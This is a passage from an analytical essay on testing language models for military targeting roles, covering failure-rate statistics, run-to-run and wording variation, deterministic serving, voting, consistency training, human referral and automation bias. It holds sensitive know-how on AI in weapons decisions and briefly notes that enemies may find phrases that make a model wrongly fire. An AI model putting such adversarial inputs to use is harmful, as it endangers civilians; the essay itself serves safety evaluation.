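| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 6% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 83 | 3.6% |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 625 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Running the same 50 cases ten times as often barely changes the bound, but spreading the original 1,000 runs over 500 cases lowers it to 0.5%.

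The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, but a plausible one. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases, and a tester can calculate it from a model's success rate a and its outcome consistency C:

ρ = (C − (2a − 1)²) / (1 − (2a − 1)²).

The GAIA scores on Princeton's dashboard give a correlation of about 0.57 for GPT-5.5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both values are somewhat too high because each task had only a few runs. The correlation could also differ for a model that rarely fails.

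A tester cannot estimate the correlation between runs from a record with no failures, because the scores are all zero and have no variance. The design effect is also only an approximation in that case. A cautious tester can instead count each case once, however many times the model ran it, which gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 6%, in the example. That bound holds whatever the correlation between runs, provided that the cases are a fair sample and independent of one another. Fifty reports by one officer about one road would not meet that condition.

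### A crossed test of cases, wordings and runs

Repeated runs still help show where failures come from. To separate run-to-run inconsistency from prompt sensitivity, the tester can use a crossed design, presenting every case in every wording and repeating each combination several times. For reports on trucks, the wordings might be a full written account, a clipped radio message, a list of sensor readings, the facts in reverse order, and a hurried message with typing errors.

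Besides repeating each task, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of the task's instructions. The models generally performed well under simulated technical faults but differed substantially in how well they performed on paraphrases, which is a reason to use some of a test's trials to vary the wording. The study measures robustness to paraphrasing by dividing the success rate on the paraphrases by the success rate on the originals, with a maximum score of 1. Gains in some cases can cancel out losses in others in that ratio, so a test for lethal force has to keep the counts for each case.

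The tester also has to decide how to divide the budget. If each of k cases has its own w paraphrases with r runs each, the variance of the average failure rate is

V(case)/k + V(wording)/(kw) + V(run)/(kwr),

where the three V terms are the parts of the variance that come from cases, wordings and runs. More cases reduce every term, while more runs reduce only the last one. It therefore makes sense to use many cases with a few wordings and two or three runs each, and to repeat a smaller subset 20 times or more to measure run-to-run inconsistency closely. If the wordings are fixed templates that every case shares, the formula needs a fourth term, V(template)/w. No number of extra cases reduces that term, so five templates reveal little about how the model would respond to a sixth.

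### Which numbers to report

A hypothetical test has 200 cases for which only "hold" is lawful. Each model gets every case in five wordings, ten times per wording, for a total of 10,000 runs. Two models each answer "engage" in 40 runs. The first does so on only four cases, in all ten runs of the radio wording and never in the other wordings. The second does so once on each of 40 cases, spread evenly over the five wordings.

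| Number reported | Concentrated failures | Scattered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Failure rate under the worst wording | 2% | 0.4% |
| Share of cases that ever flip to "engage" | 2% | 20% |
| Failure rate for the worst combination of case and wording | 100% | 10% |

A commander who saw only the average would expect either model to return one wrongful "engage" per 250 reports. But if the four cases were all trucks parked at clinics, a patrol that reported such trucks by radio might get a wrongful "engage" every time.

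Averages also mix easy cases with hard ones. Suppose a test has 1,000 independent cases, 50 of them near clinics. A model that misjudged 16 of those 50 and got everything else right would have a failure rate of 1.6% on average but 32% near clinics. Even if the model made no errors on all 1,000 cases, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3% only for that mix of cases, and would still be 6% for cases near clinics.

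The share of cases that ever flip tends to grow with the number of wordings and runs, so a report of that share has to include both. The share also has a margin of error. For example, four flipped cases out of 200 are compatible with a true share of up to about 4.5%. The worst of five wordings will look worse than it really is, because the tester picked it for a score that partly reflects chance. Running that wording again on fresh cases corrects for this.

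### What more trials cannot cure

Statistical bounds apply only to the kinds of cases the tester sampled. Suppose 10% of the messages a model receives in service are of a kind the test omitted, and the model fails on 20% of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 2%, even if it completed a million test trials without a failure.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon system that developers train on data from many environments but validate only in temperate parts of Europe. The system then performs worse in the tropics or East Asia. Repeated tuning can increase this risk by fitting the system to the place where developers test it. These failures are hard to detect because nobody can fully inspect how the model makes its decisions. The example concerns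 physical surroundings, but a language model tuned until it passes one set of reports could fail on others in the same way.

Testing more densely within the chosen range also has limits. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* warns that machine-learning systems often respond chaotically to slight changes in input. It adds that, without an underlying theory of these systems, it is difficult to infer from the tested points how a system will behave between or beyond them. An engineer who has tested a beam at two loads can usually predict how it will behave at a load in between, but a tester has no comparable basis for predicting a language model's answer to a wording halfway between two others.

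Paraphrases written by a language model are a particular weakness because they tend to be tidy, while an operator under fire might type "trk w tube nr clinic 2 pax". Testing a model on a thousand of them would reveal little about how it handles such a message. Messages from exercises are a better source, and they may also reduce the problem of models reacting to signs of a test.

A clean record also stops being evidence when someone changes the model or its instructions, which is one reason to repeat a weapons review after such a change. The new test needs as many cases as the original claim did. If an update raised the failure rate to 1%, a test of 50 new cases would still produce no failures about 60% of the time.

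Changes in the reports themselves can go unnoticed unless someone keeps checking the model in service. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the answers are a reason to ask about monitoring before relying on a test result.

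### What US defence guidance requires

Pentagon guidance calls for statistical rigour, but the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it "mature". Operational testing examines a system under conditions like those in service. As of July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, showed no change to the manual.

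For the systems it does cover, the manual requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Testers must define what makes a test adequate, for example by how closely the test data match the operational environment and whether they contain the combinations of features that occur there. They must also support a new evaluation when updates or drift change the system's performance. These requirements address several problems that a larger sample cannot fix.

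The manual is less helpful on repeatability. It acknowledges that AI models are often stochastic (partly random), but it describes the variation between models trained separately on the same data, not the variation between one model's answers to the same prompt. It also lists differential testing, in which testers compare similar versions of a system and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. Testers could compare repeated runs of one model in the same way, but the manual sets no number of repeats, sample size or maximum failure rate.

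The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios, but it excludes human decision aids that do not physically act. The manual covers neither a language model on an officer's screen nor one inside an autonomous weapon, and this guidebook covers only the latter. The Department's broader *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) identifies emergent behaviour and calibrated trust as critical subjects for testing. The developmental-test office acknowledges that its formal policy on testing AI "is not yet available".

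Directive 3000.09 still applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever kind of AI they contain, and requires testing that provides "sufficient confidence". Paul Scharre (2023) of the Center for a New American Security points out that this is softer than the directive's earlier wording, "ensure". It is also more realistic, since no test can ensure that a model will never fail. It could be more demanding in practice if test planners had to specify a maximum failure rate and how confident they must be that the model stays below it, such as 95% confidence that the model wrongly answers "engage" in fewer than 1% of reports.

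### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Some industries set numerical targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also say that SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for industrial safety equipment, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. That figure is worth checking against the standard, IEC 61508, before putting it in a contract, because the range usually quoted for equipment that acts only on demand is from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and equipment that works continuously has a separate scale of failures per hour.

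By the rule of three, a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000 independent cases without a failure. Running the model that often is feasible, but preparing the cases is much harder. If a lawyer needed two minutes to mark each case, the marking alone would take 10,000 hours. Software could generate the cases, but 300,000 variations on a few hundred templates would be far from independent.

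Testing alone could not establish the aviation target either. That would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead analyse how each part can fail and combine the probabilities. They also design the system so that the analysis remains valid, and Rabanser and colleagues note that the regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in this way, so a developer who adopted the aviation target could not show that the model met it.

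Hourly targets can also be misleading for a weapon. A system that makes one decision a month and gets 1% of them wrong makes a wrong decision, on average, once in about 73,000 hours of operation, which sounds very safe. A weapon needs a target per decision, with separate limits for wrongful "engage" decisions, which can kill civilians, and wrongful "hold" decisions, which can let a missile reach a ship. Industrial targets fit the missile case better because the main danger there is that a protective system fails to act when needed.

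An enemy who discovers which object or phrase misleads a model can produce it repeatedly, whereas turbulence does not become more frequent because an aircraft handles it badly. An error rate measured in peacetime tests could therefore be far too low for combat.

A limit of one error per billion would rule out practically every weapon, including some that might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, which is a reasonable objection to borrowing these targets. Armed forces can usefully borrow the practice of deriving the limit from the severity of a failure and the number of opportunities for it. Suppose a force expects 2,000 reports a year for which only "hold" is lawful, and its commanders and lawyers decide that the model must cause no more than one wrongful attack in ten years on average. The tolerable rate is then 1 in 20,000, and a test needs about 60,000 independent cases without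 an error to support that rate. If the force can assemble only 600 cases, a clean record supports a rate of 0.5%, which would allow ten wrongful attacks a year.

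## Reducing the variation and what each remedy leaves

If a model's decisions vary more than the limit that commanders and lawyers have set, its developers can try to reduce the variation. Each of the usual remedies acts on one source of variation and either leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse, so a supplier who calls a model "more consistent" has to specify which kind of variation fell.

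### Frozen versions and batch-invariant serving

The simplest remedy is to stop changing the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud providers may replace the model behind an existing name without telling users. OpenAI offers an identifier that helps users notice such changes, but promises only "mostly consistent" results. An armed force can avoid the problem by keeping the model's files on its own hardware. It must then either forgo later improvements, including fixes for faults that testers discover, or test the model again after each one.

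A frozen model's output can still vary at temperature zero because of rounding and server load. Batch-invariant serving prevents this by making the processor add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant arithmetic, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

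Runs that produce different texts often reach the same decision, as the Feynman example suggests. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using the serving program SGLang at three levels of load. Changing the load altered Qwen3-30B-A3B's text on 790 problems but its final answer on only 33, or 2.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, it altered the text on 484 problems and the answer on 16, or 1.2%. Batch-invariant serving removed these changes. The gain is small compared with the truck model's 15% rate of "engage" under wording A at temperature 1, but it would still matter to a force whose tolerable rate is 1 in 20,000.

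The main cost has been speed. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Detent*'s predecessors could be much slower on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that required determinism to ten that did not cut the output of the whole batch by 56%, and *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. Researchers have since found cheaper methods:

- *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that re-checks a token only when its lead over the runner-up is small.
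- Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16-bit format but calculates in 32-bit. This makes rounding errors much smaller without guaranteeing identical results.
- Xin and colleagues keep the fast calculations and fix only the choices that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs.

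If others replicate the last result, speed will no longer be a good reason to reject deterministic serving on hardware that an armed force controls.

However, Xin and colleagues state that outputs are guaranteed to match only within one deployment, one model and one set of tuned settings. Retuning their system for different traffic can change the text it produces. A headquarters server and a computer in a vehicle could therefore give different answers about the same truck, even if each gives the same answer on every run.

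### The dispute over deterministic serving

Thinking Machines Lab regards nondeterminism as a fault that engineers should fix. If identical prompts always give identical outputs, a developer who sees a test result change after an update knows that the update caused it. Determinism also helps with audits because, as Xin and colleagues note, anyone with the same deployment and settings can rerun a request and check the output bit for bit. After an unlawful attack, investigators could rerun the stored prompt to confirm that the model produced the "engage" in the log. On an ordinary server, a rerun that ended in "hold" would not show that anyone had altered the log, because the model might have answered differently the second time.

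Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the norm, because a single fixed output hides all the other answers the model might have given. If a harmful answer has probability q in each run, the chance that it appears at least once in k runs is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If q, the chance of a harmful answer on each run, is 1%, the chance of seeing at least one in 16 runs is about 15%. At temperature zero, a tester would never see the harmful answer if a safe one was more probable, however often they repeated the test. In the truck case, twenty deterministic runs of wording A would all end in "hold". By sampling at temperature 1, the tester would see the "engage" answers and learn that the case is close.

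Their experiments are less persuasive than this arithmetic. In one, they had 17 models classify texts and compared a single deterministic answer with the majority of ten sampled ones. Voting preserved more of the models' accuracy on altered texts. Claude, for example, kept 85–91% of its original accuracy with voting and 79–82% without. But the benefit may come simply from combining more answers. Two other tables, on reasoning and on harmful answers, have captions describing their values as simulated, so they should not count as measurements.

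The argument about hidden risk also depends on how the armed force runs the model. A weapon that always takes the most probable token will not draw the 1% answer by chance, but the presence of that answer suggests that a slightly different prompt might produce it. A system that samples could give the 1% answer on any run.

An armed force can have most of what both sides want. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and checking updates, but they would give priority to keeping the frequencies of different answers stable across hardware and load. A commander who relies on a measured 15% needs that stability. Sampling can also be repeatable, because software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers from each of three models at temperature 1 and reran them with the same seeds. Every answer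 matched bit for bit, even when the other requests on the server changed. Testers can therefore use many seeds to see how answers vary, and investigators can still replay the one run that led to an attack.

### Why determinism is not predictability

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but people may still be unable to predict its output for an input they have not tried. For example, a checksum program, which computes a short code from a file, always gives the same code for the same file. But if someone adds a comma to the file, nobody can predict the new code without running the program.

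Language models are less erratic than that, but their decisions can also be repeatable without being predictable. Nearly all the models in *JudgeSense* ran at temperature zero, and many still changed their verdicts when the instruction was reworded. If the truck model runs at temperature zero, an officer who has read a hundred reports in wording A will expect "hold", and will be wrong the first time a colleague uses wording B. Replaying that decision would confirm what the model did, but the officer could not have foreseen it.

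*Self-CTRL* (2026) addresses predictability more directly, by training a model so that the rules it states about its own behaviour match what it does. If the model followed a rule such as "hold until someone has identified the object", a commander could use the rule to predict how it would respond to reports that nobody had tested. But the training can remove a mismatch either by changing the behaviour to fit the rule or by relaxing the rule to fit the behaviour. Lawyers would therefore have to approve the final rule, and testers would have to check that the model follows it on new reports.

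### Fixed message templates

With a fixed template, officers fill in set fields, such as what the object looks like, who has identified it and how far away the nearest clinic is. This limits prompt sensitivity by giving the model fewer wordings to respond to.

In the truck case, where half the reports use each wording, requiring wording A would remove about half of the variance in the decisions, while requiring wording B would remove only 14%. The rate of "engage" would be 15% with wording A and 70% with wording B. The force therefore has to choose a wording by how often it leads to lawful decisions, and then test it on new cases.

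Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, review several methods of searching for the best prompt and object that the search takes extra computation and leaves the model's underlying inconsistency in place. The extra computation matters less to an armed force, which could search once and use the resulting prompt template for months, but the inconsistency is still a problem. Prompt sensitivity returns as soon as someone departs from the template, and unusual situations are the least likely to fit its fields.

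Another option is to let officers write freely and have software put their messages in a standard form. Hejabi and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Fu and colleagues (a different group from the one that measured token probabilities), in which a small model rephrases each question in words the main model handles better. The rephrasing improved accuracy on several kinds of questions. In a targeting system, though, the rewriting model might drop the clinic from the report or produce varying output, so testers would have to include it in every trial.

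A template also leaves variation inside the fields, where one officer may type "near" and another "beside". It may not control which documents the software retrieves either. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) found that paraphrases of a question often retrieved entirely different sets of documents. Searching by coordinates and time rather than by the officer's words would avoid some of this variation.

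### Averaging over option orders

The system can cancel a preference for one position in the list by asking the question with the options in each order and combining the results. In the earlier example, with a one-point preference for the first option, the truck model under wording B answers "hold" in 54% of runs when "hold" is first and 14% when "engage" is first. Averaging the gaps between the scores returns the original 30%, while averaging the two percentages gives 34%. Either method removes the effect of order, but the model still mostly answers "engage" because the wording has not changed.

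This is easy with access to the scores. Without them, the system can only combine separate answers. If it ran each order once in this example, the two answers would conflict about 53% of the time. Someone must decide in advance whether a conflict should lead to "hold", more runs or a call to an officer.

Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before each run. This needs no extra runs, but it turns the model's preference based on the options' order into run-to-run inconsistency, because the decision on any one truck then depends partly on the shuffle.

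Asking each question with the two options in both orders doubles the computation. That is easier to justify for a model such as Llama 4 Maverick, which strongly favoured the second option, than for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which showed no clear preference for either position.

### Majority voting

In majority voting, the system runs the same prompt several times and takes the most common answer. If each run says "hold" with probability p, the chance that at least three of five do so is

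p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

Under wording A, where p is 0.85, the three terms are 0.444, 0.392 and 0.138, for a total of about 97%. Under wording B, where p is 0.30, they are 0.002, 0.028 and 0.132, for a total of about 16%. The table also shows how often two officers would get conflicting decisions.

| Votes per decision | "Hold" under A | "Hold" under B | Conflict if both officers send B | Conflict if one sends A and the other B |
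|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 30% | 42% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 16% | 27% | 82% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 2% | 3% | 98% |

Taking a majority vote across repeated runs reduces run-to-run noise but increases the effect of wording. It favours the answer the model gives most often, so it helps only when that answer is right. If the tube is a drainpipe, a majority vote of five runs cuts the rate of wrong decisions from 15% to 3% under wording A but raises it from 70% to 84% under wording B.

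Voting over five runs changes the truck model's answers by almost the same amount as halving the temperature, which needs only one run. This comparison assumes that a single token determines the answer. If a model reasons before answering, voting combines several lines of reasoning and may have a larger effect.

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), cited by Hejabi and colleagues, found that voting across different versions of a prompt gave the highest overall accuracy on 11 classification tasks. Hejabi and colleagues also cite work showing that correct answers tend to repeat across versions while wrong ones scatter. This pattern is a good reason to trust a majority when many wrong answers are possible, as in arithmetic, but a much weaker one when the only options are "engage" and "hold", because every wrong answer is then a vote for the same option.

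Voting across wordings can remove the advantage of one officer's phrasing. Suppose the system rewrites each report for every vote, choosing wording A or B with equal probability. The chance of "hold" is then 57.5% per vote and 64% after five votes, whichever wording the officer used. Two identical reports would still get conflicting decisions 46% of the time. With enough votes, the decision would almost always be "hold", but only because the two wordings are equally likely. If the software chose wording B twice as often as wording A, the chance of "hold" would be 48% per vote, and with enough votes the decision would almost always be "engage". The people who choose the wordings therefore influence the decision and need a reason other than convenience for their choice.

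### Training for consistent answers

Developers can also train the model itself to be more consistent. *Position* (2026) argues that ordinary training is poorly suited to this because it mostly scores each answer separately, while consistency is a relation between several answers. Consistency training scores them together. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) explains that this method encourages a model to respond the same way to clean and altered versions of an input.

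Hejabi and colleagues' training method, F²C, does not require correct answers. The model answers each question in 4 to 15 versions of the prompt and is then trained to give the majority answer to every version. If no answer is given to more than half of the versions, the method skips the question. A second part of the training makes the model process versions where its answer was less confident or differed from the majority more like those where it confidently gave the majority answer.

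F²C raised agreement between versions by an average of 11.62% across 11 sets of language tasks, and average performance improved on 9 of them. In the same comparison, an earlier method that pulled all the versions towards their average, instead of towards the confident majority, slightly reduced agreement. Training with F²C on one set raised agreement on another in 64 of 80 pairings but not in the other 16, so an armed force could not assume that training on reports about trucks would make a model's decisions about boats more consistent.

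The greater danger is that training on majority answers can make a model consistently wrong. Suppose the truck near the clinic is harmless, and the model answers "engage" under eight of fifteen wordings and "hold" under seven. The method would train the model to answer "engage" under all fifteen. Its answers would then agree perfectly, but all of them would be wrong, and testers would no longer see the disagreement that might have alerted them.

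The rise in average performance suggests that the majority answer was usually right on Hejabi and colleagues' tasks. With ambiguous reports near protected buildings, the majority answer is more likely to be wrong, and a wrong answer is more harmful. Training on answers marked by lawyers would avoid teaching the model the majority's mistakes, but it requires many marked cases. The training set should also include pairs of reports that differ in a relevant fact, such as a mortar in one and an oxygen cylinder in the other. Otherwise the model may learn to ignore differences that ought to change its decision.

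Training the model to answer consistently also does not fix an inconsistent search, which may find the clinic register for one wording and miss it for another.

### Referring disagreements to a person

A system can use disagreement between runs as a warning instead of suppressing it. It runs the prompt several times, follows the answer if every run agrees, and otherwise sends the case to an officer. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, answers were more often correct when repeated runs followed similar steps, which gives some reason to expect the referred cases to include many of the mistakes.

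With five independent runs, the chance of a unanimous "engage" is the single-run chance multiplied by itself five times. Under wording B that is

0.7⁵ = 0.168,

or about 17%. The last row of the table uses wording A for three of the five runs and wording B for two.

| Wording of the five runs | All "hold" | All "engage" | Referred to an officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 0.008% | 56% |
| B | 0.2% | 17% | 83% |
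| Three A, two B | 6% | 0.2% | 94% |

Referral is a large improvement on majority voting, under which wording B led to "engage" 84% of the time. But if the truck is harmless, about one report in six would still lead to a wrongful attack without an officer reviewing the report. Nearly all the decisions the system makes alone under this wording are to attack. Reducing unanimous "engage" answers to below 1% would take 13 runs.

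Mixing the wordings across the same five runs lowers the rate much further, from 17% to about 0.2%, because the model has to choose "engage" under both. This works only if the set includes a wording that makes the model more likely to choose "hold". If every wording resembled wording B, or if all of them omitted the same important fact, the runs could all produce the same mistake.

Remedies that make the runs agree can disable this safeguard. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of a unanimous "engage" under wording B from 17% to 43%. At temperature zero with batch-invariant serving, the chance is 100%, so the system never refers the case. Training a model for consistency could similarly reduce disagreement between wordings. A developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning therefore has to keep random sampling in the runs used to detect it, and record the seeds if investigators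 need to replay those runs.

The main drawback of referral is the time it takes officers. In the truck example, more than half the reports would go to an officer under either wording, though fewer would if the cases were clearer. Running the five trials at once limits the delay, but the system still has to wait for the slowest trial and then for the officer's reply. Referral also doesn't guarantee that the officer would catch a bad recommendation.

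The armed force also has to decide what the system does if no one replies. It can hold fire on a truck near a clinic until someone answers, but waiting may be more dangerous when a missile is approaching a ship, because the missile may arrive before the officer has read the report.

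## Deciding which role the system may be given

A reviewer can usually approve a language model for some roles and refuse it for others. The same model can summarise reports, recommend an action that an officer approves, or select and attack targets on its own, and inconsistent answers cause different harm in each role. The model's role depends more on how its output is used than on how the software is labelled. If a summary describes "a probable mortar team by the clinic" and the officer has thirty seconds to act, she will probably treat it as a recommendation.

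A model's role can also expand. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) launched a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Through a series of small changes, a model first used for planning could end up being used in kill chain execution. The reviewer should therefore approve one named role and require a new review before anyone uses the model in another.

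### Summarising information

Summarising is the least dangerous of these roles. The main risk is that an officer reading a summary can't see what the model left out. One run might produce "a truck carrying an unidentified tube has stopped by a clinic", and another "a truck has stopped with a possible mortar". The second summary omits the clinic and makes the tube sound more like a weapon, so the officer starts from different facts.

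Small omission rates add up across facts and across successive summaries. Suppose, as an invented example, that five facts in a patrol's log bear on whether to attack, and that the model keeps each of them in 98% of runs. If the omissions are independent, the summary includes all five facts in 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of runs. If two higher headquarters then each summarise the previous summary at the same rate, all five facts remain only 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of the time.

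The reviewer should ask for a test in which officers and lawyers go through a large set of real patrol logs and mark every fact that bears on an attack. Testers should then have the model summarise each log many times, with the documents in different orders, and count how often each fact is left out. They should separately count the summaries that make a fact sound more certain than the source did. An average similarity score would be a poor substitute, because two summaries can share nearly all their words and differ only in whether they mention a clinic.

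A summary should carry an expiry time, since a clinic may open an hour after the model writes it, but limits on area matter little. The force can prevent some of the worst omissions by displaying hospitals, schools and other protected sites directly from a database. The software should also link each sentence of the summary to its source, and an officer should have to open the original report before acting against any object in it.

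### Recommending an action that a person approves

Defenders of decision-support systems often argue that inconsistency is tolerable because a person makes the final decision. That argument depends on the officer recognising a wrong recommendation, usually after seeing only one answer.

A single answer does not show how much the answers vary. In the truck case, an officer who sends wording A and sees "engage" has received the less common answer, but nothing on the screen shows her that 85% of further runs would return "hold". The model's written reasons are little help, because another run would give reasons for the opposite answer, and these can look just as sound. An expert who read such opposing pairs of reasons on legal questions found neither side's analysis unsound.

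The software could instead run the report through the model several times, in several wordings, and show the officer a tally of the answers. For the truck, the forty runs described earlier would appear as 17 for "engage" and 23 for "hold". She could see from this split that the model's recommendation is no reason to fire, though she couldn't see which answer is right.

Approval also protects only against wrongly proposed attacks. If the model wrongly answers "hold" for a real mortar and the software shows officers only the proposed attacks, nobody reviews that answer.

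### What the West Point experiment found

Automation bias partly determines how often a person would stop a wrong attack. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this bias with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

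Each participant judged ten aircraft under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the picture obscured. After answering, participants usually received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. The table covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

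| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of the rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the advice was wrong (estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of the rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the 3.9% figure understates the risk, because it appears from the totals to include rounds in which the AI was right. The 8.3% estimate (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) is a better guide to what happens when a model gives bad advice.

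Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as aversion to algorithms, which was about equally common in both groups. Those figures also need caution, because the same totals suggest that they include participants who had already answered correctly and so had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to members of the public. The cadets reasonably relied on it, but the sources described as extensively tested were no more accurate in this experiment. An armed force could therefore make well-trained officers more likely to accept a model's mistakes by telling them it is thoroughly tested when nobody has measured its inconsistency.

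The results may not apply directly to targeting. The participants were volunteers in a survey, the cadets were not yet officers, and the advice did not come from a language model. Everyone also looked at the aircraft and answered before receiving advice. An officer who sees "engage" first, and has only the model's description of the truck, has less chance of catching the error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people are more likely to miss a system's errors when it is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. The remaining mistakes of a steadier model might therefore be harder to catch.

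### How much protection approval provides

The experiment still allows a rough estimate of the share of reports on a harmless truck that would end in a wrongful attack. If officers approve a wrong "engage" as often as participants followed wrong advice, that share is the rate at which the system wrongly recommends "engage" multiplied by the rate at which participants followed wrong advice.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
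|---|---|---|
| Model answers "engage" | 15% | 70% |
| Wrongful attack, at the cadets' rate | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Wrongful attack, at the public's rate | 2.7% | 12.7% |

At the cadets' rate, approval prevents about eleven in twelve wrongful attacks. But wording B still leads to almost five times as many as wording A, because approval reduces both rates by the same factor. A force with 2,000 such reports a year could expect 25 wrongful attacks a year with wording A and 116 with wording B, whereas the limit in the earlier example was one every ten years.

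Human approval would make a better model much easier to test. Without it, showing that the model meets the limit of 1 error in 20,000 takes about 60,000 independent cases without an error. If officers really approved only 8.3% of wrong recommendations, the model could fail twelve times as often and still meet the limit, so about 5,000 such cases would be enough. The claim that human approval makes inconsistency tolerable is therefore partly right, but the benefit depends on how often officers approve wrong recommendations, which the force has to measure with its own officers.

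The reviewer should expect officers to approve the model's errors at a higher rate on hard cases. The calculation assumes that officers are at least as good at spotting these errors on difficult reports as on easy ones, but a blurred picture of a tube could mislead both the model and the officer. The reviewer should ask for a trial in which serving officers receive some deliberately wrong recommendations, at the pace and with the information they would have in service. The results should include how long the officers took and how often they approved the recommendations.

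Several measures would make the officer's approval more meaningful. The force can restrict recommendations to places where she can see the object independently, such as through a live camera, and to kinds of target that she can check in the time available. It can also cap the number of recommendations per hour. Rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than approving it. According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias supports designs that make people verify the advice independently. For example, the officer could record her own judgement before the software shows the model's.

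### Selecting and attacking targets unaided

Without an approver, the model's variation directly determines which objects the weapon attacks. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

N × e,

where N is the number of harmless objects the weapon assesses and e is the chance that the model answers "engage" for each of them. Limits on area and time reduce N. In the earlier example of ten trucks in a morning, wording B would lead to about seven attacks, all of them wrongful if the trucks are harmless. An officer who activated the weapon for only one hour of a six-hour morning should expect about one. The model is no better in the second case, but it has fewer chances to do harm.

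Limits on target type can reduce e by excluding objects that are ambiguous to models. A weapon that may attack only incoming missiles far from land encounters fewer such objects than one that assesses trucks in a town. The force can also cap the number of attacks per activation, in case one template causes errors in every copy of the model. With a cap of one, the weapon has to wait for an officer after its first attack.

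Ordinary software should enforce these limits after the model has answered. If "do not attack within 500 metres of a clinic" is only in the prompt, the model may follow it in some runs and not in others. A program that compares coordinates with a map will apply it every time, provided the map is right.

An operator can override the weapon only with a working link, enough time and some sign that the weapon is about to make a mistake. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon should stop attacking by default. That is the safe choice when the possible target is a truck near a clinic, but it gives up one of the main advantages supporters of delegation hope to gain, the ability to keep attacking without a link.

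The reviewer should ask for tests of the complete weapon, including the sensors and the software that writes the prompt, on enough independent cases to show whether the failure rate is within the force's limit. The results should include the average failure rate and the rates for the worst wording and the worst kind of case. A separate team should also try to find objects and phrases that make the weapon fire wrongly, since an enemy will do the same.

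### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Whether current models are ready for this role became a public dispute in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) traces the dispute to autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to drop its usage restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

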